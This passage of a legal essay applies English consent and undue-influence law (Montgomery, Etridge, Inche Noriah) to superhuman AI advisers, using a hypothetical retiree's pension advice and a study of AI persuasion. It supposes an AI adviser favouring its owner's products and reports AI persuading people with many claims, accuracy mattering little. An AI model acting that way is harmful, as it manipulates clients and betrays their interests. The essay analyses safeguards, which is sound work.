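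Berz argues that under English law, patients are entitled to know when AI plays a meaningful role in their diagnosis or treatment, especially if it largely replaces the doctor's judgment or makes up for a lack of expertise. If a system is known to perform worse for a group the patient belongs to, the extra risk of misdiagnosis may be material. If nobody has tested the system on that group, there may be no duty to say so. A company could therefore benefit from not testing, although a court could find that it should have known about a weakness that a cheap test would have revealed.

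Some American states now have statutes that require clinicians to disclose their use of AI. In Texas, a law in force since September 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI generates, according to TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*. A second law, in force since January 2026, covers AI used in treatment. The law firm Phelps Dunbar says patients must receive a clear notice in plain language by the date of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that other states have continued to regulate clinical AI this year, some by requiring informed consent as well as disclosure.

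An earlier article by the same firm, Holland & Knight (2025), suggests that a Texas patient could use the notice to decide whether to seek care elsewhere. That choice will disappear if every hospital adopts similar systems. A general notice also omits the information that would help her most, such as the system's recommendation, whether her doctor agrees with it, and how well the system has performed for patients like her.

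### Consent to drugs that nobody fully understands

Someone might reply that patients already consent to drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. Berz agrees that patients need not understand how an AI system works, any more than how a drug acts on the body. In *Montgomery*, the court cited the information sheets that come with medicines as a sign that ordinary people can understand medical risks. Patients use these sheets to learn about side effects, and few need to know the biochemistry.

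This is a good answer to the worry that nobody can consent to advice without an explanation of how the system produced it. If a system recommends amputating a patient's leg, she can understand what losing it would mean without knowing how the system detected the need for amputation.

The comparison is weaker for testing, because the approval marks for medical AI do not offer the assurance that Berz sees in drug regulation. A developer could run its own trial of following the system's advice. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 patients who followed it were alive after five years, compared with 600 of 1,000 who had the usual care. A patient could weigh those figures much as she would weigh the results of a drug trial. But a drug stays the same after its trial, while the developer might update the system a month later. The trial also combines 1,000 different recommendations. If the system advises a patient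 to have an amputation, she needs to know how she is likely to do afterwards, and most of the 700 survivors may only have taken tablets.

A company also cannot make up for missing tests by telling patients that the tests are missing. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, want ethicists to separate respect for patients' choices from the duties to benefit patients and treat them justly. Regulators keep some drugs off the market even though a well-informed patient might be willing to take them, and they could do the same with an untested adviser.

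When a treatment is unique to one patient, the only figures for its risks may be the system's own. The patient should then hear where those figures came from and how reliable similar estimates have been. If the system had estimated a 75 per cent chance of survival for each of 500 earlier patients, and 370 of them had survived, she would have some reason to trust its estimate for her, even though no doctor could confirm it. If nobody had kept such a record, a reasonable person would want to know that before agreeing to the treatment.

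## Etridge: an independent adviser as the check on consent

A client who has heard every material risk may still not have agreed freely. She may have trusted her adviser so completely that she would have signed anything, or given in to someone who stood to gain. English courts can undo a transaction if they find undue influence, meaning that pressure or abuse of trust produced her consent. They do not have to decide whether the transaction was wise, so they could apply the doctrine to an adviser whose advice nobody can judge. A company that wants a transaction to stand often makes sure the client sees an independent solicitor before she signs.

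### When a court infers undue influence

The leading authority is the House of Lords' decision in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001). Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all five judges supported, described two forms of misconduct: open pressure, such as an unlawful threat, and abuse of a relationship in which one person trusts or depends on another. In *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), a father who was short of money got his inexperienced children to mortgage their future inheritance to pay his debts. The children had no direct evidence that he had pressured them, but the judge inferred it from the circumstances, and the father, who never came to court, offered no other explanation.

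A person who alleges undue influence must prove it. It is usually enough to show that she trusted the other party with her affairs, or was under that party's control, and that the transaction is hard to explain by ordinary motives. Lawyers call this a presumption of undue influence, and the other party can rebut it by showing that she decided freely. A financial adviser need not explain a £50 bottle of whisky from a client at Christmas, but he must explain the gift of her house, and the more she loses by a transaction, the better his explanation must be.

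In some relationships, such as doctor and patient or solicitor and client, the law presumes influence and the defendant cannot dispute it. The patient or client must still show that the transaction calls for an explanation. Marriage is not one of these relationships, because husbands and wives often make each other large gifts out of affection.

AI advisers are not on the list either, but Lord Nicholls said that nobody could list every relationship of this kind. A woman who had followed a system's advice about her pension for ten years could probably show that she trusted it. Her claim would be against the company that ran it.

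The company might find it hard to explain a good recommendation. Ordinary motives may not account for a superhuman adviser's most valuable advice, and if nobody can follow the system's reasons, excellent advice could look like abuse. The company's best answer would often be that it earned only its usual fee from the transaction, because the court infers that the trusted party put its own interests first.

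### Homes charged for husbands' debts

The House of Lords heard eight appeals together. In each case a wife had charged her share of the family home to a bank, so the bank could take the home if her husband or his company did not repay a loan. In seven, the bank wanted possession and the wife replied that she had signed under her husband's undue influence. In the eighth, a wife sued the solicitor who had advised her.

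The banks had not pressured anyone themselves, but under *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* (1994), a bank could lose its security if the husband had wronged his wife and the bank had not taken reasonable steps to guard against this. Lawyers say a bank in this position is "put on inquiry", although Lord Nicholls pointed out that it does not have to inquire into anything. It only has to make sure somebody explains the risks to the wife.

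The Court of Appeal had wanted the rule to apply only if the bank knew that the couple lived together or that the wife trusted her husband with her finances. Lord Nicholls thought banks could not be expected to probe a marriage and needed a simpler rule. He held that a bank is put on inquiry whenever a wife guarantees her husband's debts, and whenever the relationship between guarantor and borrower is not commercial. In *Credit Lyonnais v Burch* (1997), for example, a junior employee had guaranteed her employer's overdraft without limit and given a charge over her flat.

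Lord Nicholls did not think most of these guarantees were suspicious, since a wife may live on the income from her husband's business and want to save it. The rule requires a fairly cheap precaution in every case because a bank cannot tell which few wives need it. A similar rule for AI advisers could require an independent check whenever a system recommended that a client put more than half her savings into its owner's products, so nobody would first have to find out how much she trusted the system.

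### What the solicitor must do

Banks did not want to explain the risks themselves, partly because wives might later claim that a manager had promised to keep supporting the business. They relied on a solicitor's written confirmation that he had advised the wife. Lawyers for the wives called this system "a charade", and Lord Nicholls found the quality of the advice in some of the cases disturbing. He set out the steps that banks and solicitors should follow in future:

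1. The bank writes to the wife and asks her to choose a solicitor. It explains that once he has advised her and she has signed, she should not be able to dispute that the documents bind her.
2. The bank sends the solicitor the purpose of the loan, the husband's current debts, and the amount and terms of the new borrowing. If the husband will not let the bank share this information, the transaction cannot go ahead. The bank must also pass on any suspicion that he has misled or pressured her.
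3. The solicitor meets the wife in person, without her husband. He explains why he is there and checks that she wants him to act for her.
4. He explains the documents in plain language, including that she could lose her home or go bankrupt.
5. He discusses how serious the risk is. This covers how much she could owe, whether the bank can lend more without asking her, and what other assets the couple could use to repay the debt.
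6. He tells her that the decision is hers alone. He asks whether she wants to go ahead or would like him to negotiate, perhaps for a lower limit on what she could owe.
7. He sends the bank his confirmation only if she agrees.

The Law Society's *Undue influence*, which gives guidance to solicitors, says this is likely to take several chargeable hours.

The solicitor does not have to approve the transaction. The Court of Appeal had said that he must refuse to act unless he was satisfied that the wife was free from improper influence and could sensibly be advised to sign. Lord Nicholls thought this went much too far. A solicitor who thinks the loan is a bad idea must tell her so and explain why, but she may have her own reasons for taking the risk. Lord Nicholls agreed with a judge who had denied in 1911 that "independent and competent advice means independent and competent approval". The solicitor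 must stop acting only in exceptional cases, where the wife is obviously being gravely wronged.

The solicitor also does not have to certify that the wife is free from her husband's influence. Lord Nicholls thought that many wives would be outraged by the questions this would require, and that solicitors had neither the training nor the information to answer them reliably.

This leaves a gap, because a wife may understand the documents perfectly and still sign for fear of refusing. Lord Hobhouse warned against treating a wife's understanding as proof that she signed freely. He also thought an unlimited guarantee should make a bank wonder whether anyone independent had really advised her, since a careful adviser would have asked for a limit.

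### The aunt who gave away her property

An independent lawyer may be honest and still fail to protect his client. In *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar*, which the Privy Council decided in 1928, a very old woman who could not read had given land in Singapore to her nephew. He managed all her affairs, according to the legal blog post *Fiduciary Relationships*. The trial judge found for her, but the Court of Appeal found for her nephew, as recorded in the opening of the judgment in SupremeToday's *Inche Noriah binte Mohamed Tahir Versus Shaik Allie bin Omar* (1928).

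A lawyer had established before the donor signed that she understood the gift and was making it freely. But he had not asked enough to discover that she was giving away almost everything she owned. He also did not tell her that she could leave the property to her nephew in her will, which would have let her keep it for the rest of her life and change her mind. The Privy Council set the gift aside.

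Lord Hailsham said the nephew had to prove that the gift came from the "free exercise of independent will". Independent advice was the most obvious way to prove this, though not the only one. The lawyer's advice was not enough because he did not know the facts that mattered most to the donor's decision.

A checker therefore needs both independence and sufficient knowledge. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls required the bank to share its information with the solicitor. He was less strict about independence and allowed the solicitor to act for the husband too, since a separate solicitor would cost more and a wife might prefer one she already knew. He thought this was safe because a solicitor owes duties to the wife alone when advising her. She can sue him for bad advice, and he must withdraw if his other duties might inhibit his advice.

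### A human checker for a superhuman adviser

Suppose Ruth Cole, a retired teacher of 68, has £400,000 in savings. An AI adviser she has used for years recommends putting £300,000 into a private property fund that allows no withdrawals for ten years. The company that runs the adviser also runs the fund and charges 2 per cent a year.

A solicitor could do most of what *Etridge* requires without knowing whether the fund is a good investment. He could tell Ruth that the company will earn about £6,000 a year from her if the fund's value stays level, that she could lose most of her money, and that she is free to refuse. He could also ask what she would have left, which the lawyer in *Inche Noriah* did not ask. He could then talk to her about how she lives and calculate how long the money would last. If she spends £15,000 a year more than her pension, the remaining £100,000 will run out in less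 than seven years, about three years before she can withdraw anything from the fund. Investing £150,000 instead would leave her enough for more than 16 years.

But the solicitor cannot tell Ruth whether the fund will do better than ordinary shares. A solicitor advising a wife in *Etridge* could at least see from the bank's figures that her husband's business was failing and tell her not to sign. Lord Hobhouse thought that banks were as well placed as anyone to judge whether the husband's plan made sense. Perhaps no person could judge a superhuman adviser's plan. If the solicitor advised clients against everything he did not understand, he would steer them away from the system's best ideas as well as its worst.

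The company could give him useful facts, as banks must. It could tell him how earlier recommendations of this kind had turned out, how confident the system was, and whether the system had included funds that other companies owned in its comparison. An engineer could also rerun the system as if a rival managed the fund, to test whether it put its owner's interests before Ruth's.

### A second AI system as the checker

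Another AI system might have the skill to assess the property fund, but it might not be independent. If the same company made both systems, the second might also favour the company's funds or have the same fault as the first. Lord Nicholls's reason for letting one solicitor act for both spouses does not apply to a second AI system, because it owes Ruth no duties of its own and she cannot sue it.

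A system from another company would have no reason to favour the fund, though it could still make the same mistakes if it had learned from the same material. It would also need the full file, because a summary written by the first system could leave out Ruth's spending, and the second system would then be as badly informed as the lawyer in *Inche Noriah*. Ruth or her solicitor should provide that file and choose the second system, since a company choosing its own checker would be tempted to pick one that rarely objected.

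The solicitor and the second system could then divide the work. The solicitor would make sure that Ruth understood the stakes and knew she could refuse. The second system would act like the opponent in a debate and look for specific faults that the solicitor could verify in the fund's accounts, such as three-quarters of its money being in one office building.

### How well AI systems persuade

Ruth might listen to all this and still tell the solicitor that she is sure the recommendation is right. Her confidence could come from the quality of the advice or from the system's skill at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on the second possibility, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations.

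In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of these debaters, 43 returned after practising against the AI system and studying what it would have said in their place.

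| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | Extra points gained by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters' improvement after coaching was not statistically significant. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

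In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21p compared with the control group, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by about 7p.

AI seems to have done better mainly because it supplied more information. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Groups of persuaders that made more claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones did.

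Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

### What a client's agreement is worth

Ruth's agreement is evidence of sound advice only if clients are more likely to accept sound advice than unsound advice. Suppose 50 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are unsound, and clients accept 90 per cent of the sound ones. If they accept only 20 per cent of the unsound ones, about 1.2 per cent of the accepted advice will be unsound, compared with 5 per cent of all advice. If they accept 80 per cent of the unsound ones, the figure will be 4.5 per cent, and a court will learn almost nothing from the client's agreement. A more persuasive system will push both acceptance rates towards 100 per cent unless clients can recognise bad advice.

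A client's confidence adds little, because a single adviser can raise it even when she is wrong, as the COVID-19 experiments found.

However, Hackenburg and colleagues studied people discussing public policy with strangers, not clients consulting advisers. The participants risked only part of a £1 bonus by changing their minds. Somebody deciding whether to lock up most of her savings might check the facts more carefully. But she would also have asked for the advice and might already trust the adviser, which could make her easier to persuade. The researchers also told the AI systems which side to argue for, whereas an adviser should be looking for the best answer. Although AI was more persuasive, more than half of the people who opposed a proposal still did not support it after the conversation.

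Persuasion is also lawful in itself. Lord Nicholls accepted that people constantly try to influence each other, and allowed a husband some exaggeration about the prospects of his business. Ruth would need evidence of something worse, such as false statements about the fund or a hidden preference for the owner's products.

Making the system write shorter messages, more slowly, is one possible precaution. In the experiment, this removed AI's advantage over the coached debaters, but Ruth would still face something as persuasive as they were. She could also miss facts she needs, because the material risks of a ten-year investment may not fit into 50 words. It might be better for her solicitor to go through a short written list of the risks and alternatives with her while the system is switched off, just as he would see a wife without her husband. The solicitor should rely on the system's figures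 and test results instead of talking to it at length, because it might persuade him too.

Ruth could also wait before signing. When the researchers recontacted participants in the policy experiments five to ten months later, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person was no longer detectable. Nobody measured the effects after a week, so the results do not show how long a cooling-off period should last. Waiting would do Ruth little harm, but it is not an option for a patient who needs surgery tomorrow.
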